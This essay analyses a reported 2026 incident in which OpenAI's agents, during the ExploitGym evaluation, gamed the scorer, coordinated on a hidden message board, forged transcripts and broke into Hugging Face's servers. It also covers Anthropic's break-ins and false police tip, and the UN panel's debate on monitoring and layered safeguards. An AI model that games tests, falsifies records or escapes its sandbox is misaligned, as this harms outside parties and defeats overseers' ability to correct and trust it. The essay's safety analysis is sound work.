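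The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on a test they could already have passed. Within about four hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag, though OpenAI's version had no such check. Agents spent the following days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online. On either account,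 the agents were seeking a passing score, not Hugging Face's data for its own sake, and unlike the models in the blackmail tests, they weren't trying to avoid a shutdown.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused and left the board, but they were a small minority. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Training had given these models some ethical limits, but they often crossed those limits under pressure from other agents.

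METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Two of its staff and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. There was so much text that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their counts are therefore best treated as estimates. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of how those safeguards failed comes mostly from OpenAI.

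### Where control failed

The specification was faulty before the test began. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The impossible tasks made this worse because the agents had little reason to stop and report that a task was broken.

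OpenAI did not run its most useful monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, on these evaluations. The company says that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Still, the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to find.

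The agents also interfered with one of the records by developing a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it saw were small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones. The purpose was to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is limited reassurance for a control system, because a false transcript misleads a human reader just as well, whatever the agent's aim.

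OpenAI also overlooked warning signs that its working monitoring systems had detected. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, when the models were still in training. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed Artifactory, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The leaders of that response did not realise that agents had been using the service to communicate. They fixed a known security hole and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The repair did not change the behaviour that had produced the board, and after the evaluations resumed, agents had a new one by 8 July.

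Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew what its own agents were doing. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began and about seven weeks after the first sighting of the message board. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It later locked away the model's weights (its trained parameters) and paused some of its training.

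### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September, though their cause was different. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

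OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier that was missing from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The cases also complicate the question of evaluation awareness, because the models believed they were in a test while they were attacking real systems, and that belief seems to have made them less careful.

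In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Fortune* reported that the police objected that the company had taken two months to detect and report the tip. That delay was longer than the one between OpenAI's first clue and its July alert and shows the same weakness in detection.

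### Three conditions and two readings

The UN panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September, is about the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. It treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended.

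In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers have long warned could together cause people to lose control of AI: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. All three were present in July. The agents had the goal of tricking the scorer, could find and combine previously unknown software flaws, and worked in an environment with a shared service and no one reading their reasoning.

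If an incident needs all three conditions, a developer can prevent it by removing any one. The environment is the easiest to change, since OpenAI already had monitors it could have switched on. Capability is harder to give up because customers pay for it. Goals are the hardest to change because training shapes them only indirectly.

The panel gives two interpretations of what went wrong. The default is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The more serious one is that companies' current training methods can give agents "goals of their own", and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do.

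The evidence for the first is strong. OpenAI missed its early warnings and ran the evaluations without many of its usual protections. It later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. That is a large reduction from measures that already existed. But if a hundredfold cut applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, seven would remain, and the agents shared a message board that soon made one agent's discovery available to hundreds.

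The second reading also has support, because the cheating and the unauthorised communication both became more common during training. The agents tried to get out because of their training and succeeded because of poor security. A company that accepts only the security explanation will build a better sandbox and then put a more capable model with the same tendencies inside it.

"Goals of their own" is the weakest part of the second reading. The agents mostly pursued a distorted version of the goal they had been given, a passing score. The best evidence for something more is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The panel describes them as willingly risking their reward, but METR reports that recruiters on the board often approached agents with little budget left, and told one that it had already lost its chance to score. Such an agent gives up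 very little by helping. Still, helping would not improve its own score, so a simple drive for reward doesn't fully explain the behavior. OpenAI says the communication carried over from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. This carryover may also explain the help.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so outsiders have examined the more serious of the panel's two interpretations less than the other.

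The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It reports that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, that others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This position is sensible, because one incident can prove that the three conditions can occur together outside a laboratory, but it can't show how often they will, or whether people will be able to stop a more capable group of agents.

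### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject much of this framing. They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any rules. They object to phrases in the brief such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which they think shift blame from the company to the model. They also warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as if a human mind had produced it.

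Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly criticizes the word “rogue” as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues.

The critics are right that OpenAI made the decisions that mattered. It chose the tasks, ran them without its usual monitors and restarted them after the crash. But the brief makes the same point in a statement, which Tucker and colleagues quote, that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The word "misalignment" is useful even to someone who blames only the company, because OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face and needs to know why they did to prevent a repeat. An investigator can use the agents' written reasoning for this without assuming that they had feelings or a humanlike mind. The written reasoning helped to predict what the agents did next, which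 is enough to make it worth monitoring.

Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive on the remedy. They say that legal liability for corporate misconduct already justifies action, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The brief discusses liability but says that applying it to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. Those questions seem easier to answer here than in most cases, because the damage was limited, the agents belonged to a known company, and that company has said which monitors it left off. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A court may have to decide what reasonable care would have required.

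Liability would give developers a reason to pay for safeguards, but they would still need to find out which ones work. Liability could also discourage them from admitting failures. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, Laseter warns that rules that deter voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed.

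### Safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

The panel makes no recommendations, but it reviews practices from other high-risk fields as options for governments. In the press release, Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering and safety, gives incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as examples.

In aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses as well as crashes, and some reporting schemes protect people who admit honest mistakes from certain penalties. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so investigators can find a dangerous pattern before anyone dies. In medicine, doctors across a country report the side effects of drugs, which may reveal reactions too rare to appear in a trial. In cybersecurity, researchers report flaws to the software's maker and later publish them so that everyone can install the fix.

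The same reasoning applies to AI agents. The panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. If AI companies had shared a reporting system in May, others might have looked for unauthorised message boards after OpenAI first saw one. But someone at OpenAI would have had to think the sighting worth reporting, and the company's own leaders did not hear about it in time.

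Existing American laws probably would not have required a report. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that the incident likely falls below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would legally require incident reporting and borrows from nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. But it covers deployed AI systems, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal. A law written for released products could miss the most capable systems, which companies often test for months before release.

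Independent scrutiny means that someone other than the developer finds out what happened and why. METR's investigation is a good start, and OpenAI deserves credit for inviting it and for later providing more data than it had first planned. But METR had access only because OpenAI agreed to it. METR says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators have less need to worry about an airline's goodwill because they have a legal right to examine the wreckage.

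METR has called for deeper investigations that trace misbehaviour to its root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That is slow compared with the pace of new model releases, but the findings would still be useful if companies keep using similar training methods.

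### Layers that fail together

The third practice is layered protection, or defence in depth, which combines several safeguards on the assumption that each will sometimes fail. Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same actions, the second and third add nothing, and 10% still get through.

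Most real systems fall between the two, and even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss can greatly raise the combined miss rate. If 2% of dangerous actions get past all three safeguards for a shared reason, that rate is at least 2%, or 20 times the figure for independent failures. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not bring it below 2%.

The shared reason for failure might be a power cut that disables every alarm in a factory or, with AI, the agent itself. An agent that understands the safeguards can search for one action that defeats them all, so test results on agents that weren't trying to evade the safeguards may be far too optimistic. This concern is behind the panel's question of whether today's safeguards will work once agents can "understand them and plan around them".

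The number of agents matters as well. Suppose 1,200 agents each make one attempt against three independent safeguards, with a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If a successful agent can post its method on a message board, the other agents' chances rise above 0.1%.

In OpenAI's case, several layers of protection were missing at once mainly because of a company decision, not because of a clever agent. OpenAI did not apply the instructions, classifiers and monitors it uses for its public products to these internal evaluations. That left only the agents' own restraint and the sandbox, and both failed.

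Developers can make safeguards less likely to fail together by basing them on different evidence and keeping them out of the agent's reach. For example, a network log on a separate computer could reveal an intrusion that is missing from a falsified transcript. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and interruptibility, which means that people can stop it. Least privilege limits the damage even if nobody notices a problem, but someone must notice it before they can decide to stop the agent.

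Since the incident, OpenAI has made its controls more specific. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The panel's July report found a lack of measurable requirements for human oversight. This rule is one, and it sensibly makes stopping the default. But a large group of agents can do a lot in half an hour. At their average rate during the incident, the agents would have posted nearly 300 messages and files in that time, and the 30 minutes begin only when the alert reaches someone. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger automatic shutdowns.

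### The dispute over "apocalyptic" rhetoric

Several panel members warned against alarmist language on the day they released the brief. At an event in New York, AFP asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI employee who had said earlier that month that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". New Vision published the AFP report as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

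Barral was answering a question about Coxon, not criticising the brief. Ressa said at the same event that people talk about AI risk as if either killer robots were coming or nothing much mattered, and that the truth is "far more nuanced". Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that anyone who shouts loudly invites someone else to do the same. Bengio is among the best-known people warning about extreme risks from AI, so the disagreement was more about how to argue than about whether the danger is real.

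People on the other side think calm language can hide an emergency. An engineer who left Google DeepMind in July said it might already be too late to stop AI from eradicating humanity. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack was less fatalistic in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

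The investigator's warning is better supported than the other two because the investigator examined the agents' transcripts, but those transcripts can't show how many more warnings there will be. Coxon's statement, as AFP reports it, is about what developers believe. Their beliefs are relevant evidence because developers see unreleased models, but those beliefs don't measure the risk, and the panel is right that no reliable measurement exists. Barral's advice is good for a scientific report but weaker as a general rule, because scientists who speak up only about what they have established may have little to say about a danger until it has caused serious harm.

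The panel did not entirely follow its own advice. Its press release says "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and the UN news service's story, republished by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), uses "unravelling" in its opening sentence. The incident doesn't support such a strong statement, because OpenAI had left many of the traditional safeguards switched off and, by its own account, the missing monitors would have caught the agents in time. A fairer conclusion would be that nobody yet knows how well ordinary safeguards work against agents like these when a company has them switched on.

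### How well the panel raised a red flag

In March, Rokach told JNS that he expected the panel to follow AI in real time and raise red flags promptly. The September brief is the first real test of that expectation. He appears to have made no public comment on the incident or the brief, and the press release quotes only Bengio and Lu.

The brief came 62 days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, but only 26 days after OpenAI and METR published the reports the brief relies on. That is fast for 40 part-time experts in many countries, and much sooner than the 2027 annual report. The panel saved time partly by releasing an unedited version that it can correct later.

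The panel's brief still came too late to serve as an alarm. UVA Darden reports that two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US Congress introduced two AI bills. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of certain powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident. By the time the panel published, OpenAI had also changed its rules, and Anthropic had disclosed its four break-ins.

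The timing suited diplomacy better, because world leaders were gathering for the General Assembly and the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI two days later. Executives from three AI companies briefed the council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked governments for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for rapid and accurate incident reporting. Bengio went further and called for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The panel's brief could not have proposed licensing, because the panel may not prescribe policy.

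The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared global governance. The American position had not changed since the February vote on the panel's members, and the panel's brief, which made no recommendations, was unlikely to change it.

The brief is probably most useful to governments that have no AI experts to read hundreds of pages of technical reports. It gives them an account from a body that doesn't work for any of the companies involved, although some of its members have jobs at other AI developers. But the panel can't demand records from anyone. It could write about this incident because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, OpenAI admitted its part and METR got access to the transcripts. If a company doesn't disclose a future incident, the panel may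 be unable to warn governments about it.

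## Israel's access to computing power

In the JNS interview, Rokach said that Israel had talent but was too small to compete for "massive computer resources". Nine months later NVIDIA, the American company that designs most AI chips, announced that its partners would install more than 200,000 of them in Israel by 2030. His claim was right at the time and is still mostly right, but Israel's size matters less than he suggested.

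### Training, running, adapting and testing

For each token that a language model reads or writes, the computer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter. In training it does about six, because it also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. As a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

running operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens read or written

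Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers both figures.

The table below applies these formulas to a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters. It assumes a chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That is a little under half the theoretical peak speed of NVIDIA's B200, the chip in Israel's national supercomputer, in a number format commonly used for training.

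| Task | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 200 years |
| Adapt it by fine-tuning | 300 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 35 hours |
| Test it on 10,000 questions | 20 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Write one long answer | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.14 seconds |

Training takes 50,000 times as long as adapting because it uses 50,000 times as much text. The last two durations are underestimates, since chips work less efficiently when they produce text one token at a time.

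Each answer from a model takes little computing power, but the total adds up across a country. If each of Israel's roughly ten million residents asked for ten long answers a day, this model would need about 160 chips running around the clock. The actual number would be considerably higher because people tend to ask at the same hours.

Frontier models need far more compute because their developers increase both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Increasing each tenfold takes 100 times as many operations. Agents also need more compute to run and test, since one agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens to finish a task.

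### Where the computing power is

According to the July report from the panel and the United Nations, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of all these models.

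These figures support Rokach on hardware, but China produced about 2.3 notable models for each percentage point of computing power, while the United States produced about 0.8. A count of models doesn't measure their quality, companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad. Even so, a threefold difference suggests that skilled people can do a lot with limited hardware.

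The percentages cover only known clusters and are based on where those clusters are located. If an American company rented an entire site in Israel, the site's chips would count towards the 10%.

No country controls the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. At each of three steps, a single company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and NVIDIA designs them. The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, but it has much more leverage over them than Israel does.

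### The national supercomputer

In May 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds technology, chose the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius to build a national supercomputer. The investment was to exceed 500 million shekels, including 160 million from the government (Israel Innovation Authority, *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer*, 2025). By October the company had opened a data centre in Israel with 4,000 B200 chips, according to Nebius (2025).

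Companies and researchers could apply for time on the national supercomputer from January 2026. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026) lists 1,000 B200 chips at a discount, with 70% for companies and 30% for basic research. A company must request at least 16 chips and a research group at least eight, for one to six months. The Authority's *Usage Vouchers for R&D Labs* describes 1,000 chips per month, although the January announcement's phrase "over the coming years" could be read as a gradual release of 1,000 chips in total.

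Developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so a comparison with a frontier cluster needs some assumptions. Suppose a frontier run takes 10²⁷ operations and the developer has 200,000 chips as fast as the B200. (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported about that many chips, mostly of older types, at its Colossus site in 2025, and the largest clusters have probably grown since.) The times are:

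frontier cluster: 10²⁷ ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

national supercomputer: 10²⁷ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 1 billion seconds, or about 32 years

Training the model would still take about eight years on all 4,000 of Nebius's chips, and more than a century on the 300 chips for basic research. A very large cluster loses more time to broken chips and moving data, so its real speed advantage would be somewhat below 200 to 1. But even at half that ratio, the model would be obsolete many years before it was ready.

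The national machine is much better suited to smaller jobs. Its 1,000 chips could train the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch in about 73 days, well within the six-month limit. That model is about the size of a leading open-weight model from 2024. Eight chips, the smallest academic request, could adapt it in under five hours. Rokach is right about "massive" resources, but most useful work with AI doesn't need them.

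The Innovation Authority says the programme lets Israelis train models "without reliance on foreign infrastructure". The machine is in Israel, but a Dutch company runs it and it uses American chips.

### Plans for 100,000 and 200,000 chips

The government has repeatedly planned something much larger. In 2025 Jacob Nagel, a reserve brigadier general who led a national committee on AI, proposed spending 18 billion shekels on a supercomputer with 60,000 chips within two years. The supercomputer was part of a five-year programme worth 25 billion shekels.

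On 16 June 2026 the cabinet approved a different national programme, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). Its goals include 100,000 processing units, a national quantum computer and more AI training at every level. Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate, said the coming years would determine which countries lead in AI and which have to rely on technology that others develop.

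*From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, an August analysis in The Jerusalem Post, notes that the plan has no itemised budget. It treats the 100,000 chips as a statement of intentions at an undisclosed cost. At the Nagel plan's price of 300,000 shekels a chip, they would cost 30 billion shekels, more than Nagel's entire programme. The missing budget is a fair reason to doubt the target, although the analysis is hostile in tone and appeared shortly before an election in which the prime minister was promoting the plan.

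Private companies have made firmer commitments. NVIDIA announced on 30 November that four partners, Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, would deploy more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel in phases through 2030, and that the work had begun. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) values the deals at $25–30 billion and estimates that they represent a 20-fold increase in chips for local AI processing, which implies that Israel has roughly 10,000 today.

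Globes expects SDS to receive half of the chips, including 30,240 of the newer Rubin type in 2027. If one customer rented all 30,240 for a single job, and they ran no faster than B200s, the 10²⁷ run would take just over a year instead of 32 years. That would put a large training run within reach of a rich Israeli company.

It still wouldn't give Israel what Rokach says it lacks. The chips will be spread across several sites and operators, and by 2030 frontier developers will probably use much larger clusters. Many of the chips may also serve foreign customers, since SDS already leases computing power to Google and Microsoft. A chip near Tel Aviv leased to Google is no more available to a researcher at Ben-Gurion University than one in Texas. Israel gains from construction, taxes and the shorter distance to users, but the researcher still needs money to rent chips or a public programme that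 pays for them.

Electricity may slow the plan too. The deals would need an estimated 450 to 500 megawatts. The Israeli regulator stopped issuing electricity licences to data-centre developers in July and had not resumed by the end of November, according to Globes.

### Washington's permission

The United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar on 23 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Qatar has about a third of Israel's population, so a small country can acquire large computing resources if it has enough money and energy and Washington approves. Under the deal, however, up to 200,000 of those chips will sit in data centres that American companies own.

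American approval depends on politics as well as technical safeguards. In July the United States gave AI companies in the United Arab Emirates free access to chips from suppliers such as NVIDIA to reward the country for supporting American security interests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. Policy can also tighten quickly. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

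The Israeli government's stated aim is technological independence, which chips from a single foreign supplier, subject to a foreign government's export rules, can't provide. A cut-off seems unlikely, since Israel is a close American ally and NVIDIA probably wouldn't have announced 200,000 chips if it expected Washington to block them. If one did happen, a stockpile would give some protection because the chips would keep working for some years, though they go out of date quickly.

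### From a compute gap to a safety gap

The panel warns in its July report that most countries depend on AI systems "they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". A shortage of compute explains why they can't build these systems, but it only partly explains why they can't inspect or audit them.

The simplest safety tests need almost no hardware, because the tester sends questions to a model running on the company's computers and judges the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues needed only 960 responses to find that ChatGPT Health underrated emergencies. Rokach and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion got past the guardrails of leading models with prompts alone. These tests need people who know what to ask and can recognise a dangerous answer.

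Testing agents costs more. An agent that attempts 1,000 tasks five times each and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt uses 125 times as many tokens as the 10,000-question test in the table. A university could still pay for one such test, but perhaps not for repeating it with every new model and every change of tools.

To inspect what happens inside a model, evaluators need its parameters and enough chips to hold them. They can download an open-weight model's parameters, but more chips in Israel would not give them access to those of a closed model.

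Compute matters most for developing new safeguards. Each model in O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the formula above, training one of them would take about 264 days on one B200, or 33 days on eight. An Israeli research group could therefore repeat the experiment with the smallest allocation on the national supercomputer. A group without access to such chips would have difficulty checking the result or trying the method on its own language.

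A lack of compute also weakens safety indirectly, because experts tend to move to where the chips and models are. The panel notes that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing talent and influence over international standards. Developers probably give these countries less attention too. Several companies ignored the Ben-Gurion researchers' report of a jailbreak, but they would find it harder to ignore a regulator that could keep their products out of a large market.

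These gaps combine when, for example, a health ministry wants a chatbot for its rural clinics. The developer may publish good safety results in English, but the panel reports that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text. If the ministry has nobody to run its own tests, it must either trust results that probably overstate the chatbot's safety or go without a tool that might help its patients.

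### Rokach's case for education

In his April article in The Jerusalem Post, Rokach argues that Israel can't match the superpowers in hardware, so it must "double down" on its people and invest heavily in AI education at all levels. He says Israeli universities used to reserve dedicated AI courses for advanced degrees, but the Council for Higher Education has launched an accelerated track for undergraduates. His university has created two AI institutes with roughly 30 faculty members between them. He also wants schools to teach students to use AI without losing the skills education is meant to develop. As a professor in one of those institutes, he has an interest in such spending, but the evidence mostly supports his argument.

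The Innovation Authority reported in 2025 that Israel ranks at the top worldwide for the quality and density of its AI talent but has a significant shortage of AI professionals. The agency's job includes promoting Israeli technology, so the shortage is easier to believe than the more flattering ranking. The shortage also supports Rokach's remedy more directly.

The government's measures are modest compared with his proposal. According to the August analysis, they include 30 hours of AI lessons a year for pupils in the eighth and ninth grades and a plan to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, three of whom had agreed. According to NEWSru.co.il's *В Израиле создан Национальный институт искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the government also announced a National AI Institute in November, to operate within the AI directorate in the prime minister's office. Under the June programme, the institute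 is meant to connect government, universities, industry and investors.

Education can make up for missing compute in adapting and testing models, where a skilled team with eight chips can do more than a weak team with 800. But training frontier models requires both talent and compute, and a researcher who wants to study very large training runs will go where companies carry them out. If Israel pays only for education, it may train staff for American laboratories. The plan to bring scientists home suggests that this already happens. A public machine with 1,000 chips gives some of those people a reason to stay, even though it can't rival a frontier cluster.

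Education is also slow. A student who starts a three-year degree now will graduate into a very different field, and a ninth-grader is even further from graduating. Retraining doctors, engineers and civil servants would bring results sooner, and Israel has begun programmes to move people with advanced degrees into AI.

Rokach bases this argument on Israel's competitive edge and economy, not on safety. More AI graduates won't necessarily make AI safer, because most will probably build products. To advance his two safety aims, some of the money would have to go toward training people who test models for hospitals, investigate incidents and advise regulators. The panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

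### The November brief and other routes to capacity

The main finding of the panel's second thematic brief, published in November 2026, is that countries can build AI capacity without developing frontier models. They can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel says the choice should depend on the problem, available resources and national priorities. Results on any route depend on investment in data, suitable compute, skills, ways of working and institutions.

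The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, says that AI applications for specific tasks have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. It also says that counts of chips, models and trained people "tell only part of the story", because countries also need institutions that can evaluate and govern AI.

This fits Rokach's emphasis on people, but the panel gives data a larger role. It finds that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value, though they now attract the least investment. A chip bought this year will be well behind the best within a few years, but a hospital can keep using a well-labelled set of local medical records to adapt and test each better model that appears.

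The panel is too optimistic when it says that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by taking these routes. A country that uses only a narrow model to read X-rays avoids the errors of a general chatbot in its clinics, but it is still exposed to fraud, cyberattacks and faulty AI agents from elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, had nothing to do with which AI systems Hugging Face used.

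**Shared infrastructure.** Countries or universities can pool their money for one large machine. If ten countries have 100 chips each, each would need two years to train the 70-billion-parameter model alone, but all 1,000 chips together could train it in 73 days. Pooling doesn't create more compute, though. With equal shares, each country would get the whole machine for about 36 days a year, so training that model would use up two years of its share. The members would have to agree on whose work comes first. Some countries also forbid hospitals to send patient data abroad, and the host could cut the others off in a dispute.

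UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global AI hub, modelled on the UN's centre for climate technology, to coordinate technical help and technology transfer. Such a hub would be easier to agree on than a shared supercomputer, but it would not by itself supply chips.

The panel says countries can adapt language models at modest cost with an open-weight model, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The developer can't take back a downloaded model, but it can stop releasing new ones. Fine-tuning a model, even just to improve its grammar in a particular language, can also weaken its safeguards, so whoever does it has to test the model's safety again.

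Native speakers write local-language test sets with questions that reflect how people in their country speak and what they ask about. Rokach's article shows why this matters with an example in which AI scored 79% on questions about American culture and 12% on questions about Ethiopian culture. The July report adds that safeguards developed elsewhere may not fit a scam in East Africa, which might involve mobile-money services and local languages.

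These sets are cheap and need hardly any compute. If a native speaker takes 20 minutes to write and check each question, 1,000 questions take about 333 hours, or a little over eight working weeks. At the speed in the table, one chip could produce the answers in about five minutes. If the model gets 5% of them wrong, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, which is good enough to compare two products but not to rule out a rare, deadly mistake.

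Someone has to keep part of the test set private so that it stays out of training data. A test can reveal a problem, but a country still needs the skill to fix an open model, or enough influence to make a company fix a closed one. Testing is still probably the best value for a poor country among the options here, and it suits Rokach's remedy because nearly all of the cost is skilled work.

The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI to help countries pay for AI capacity, and the panel says in its July report that such financing "may help". A 2025 UN report on financing capacity-building lists compute, data sets, AI models and digital literacy among the foundations countries need.

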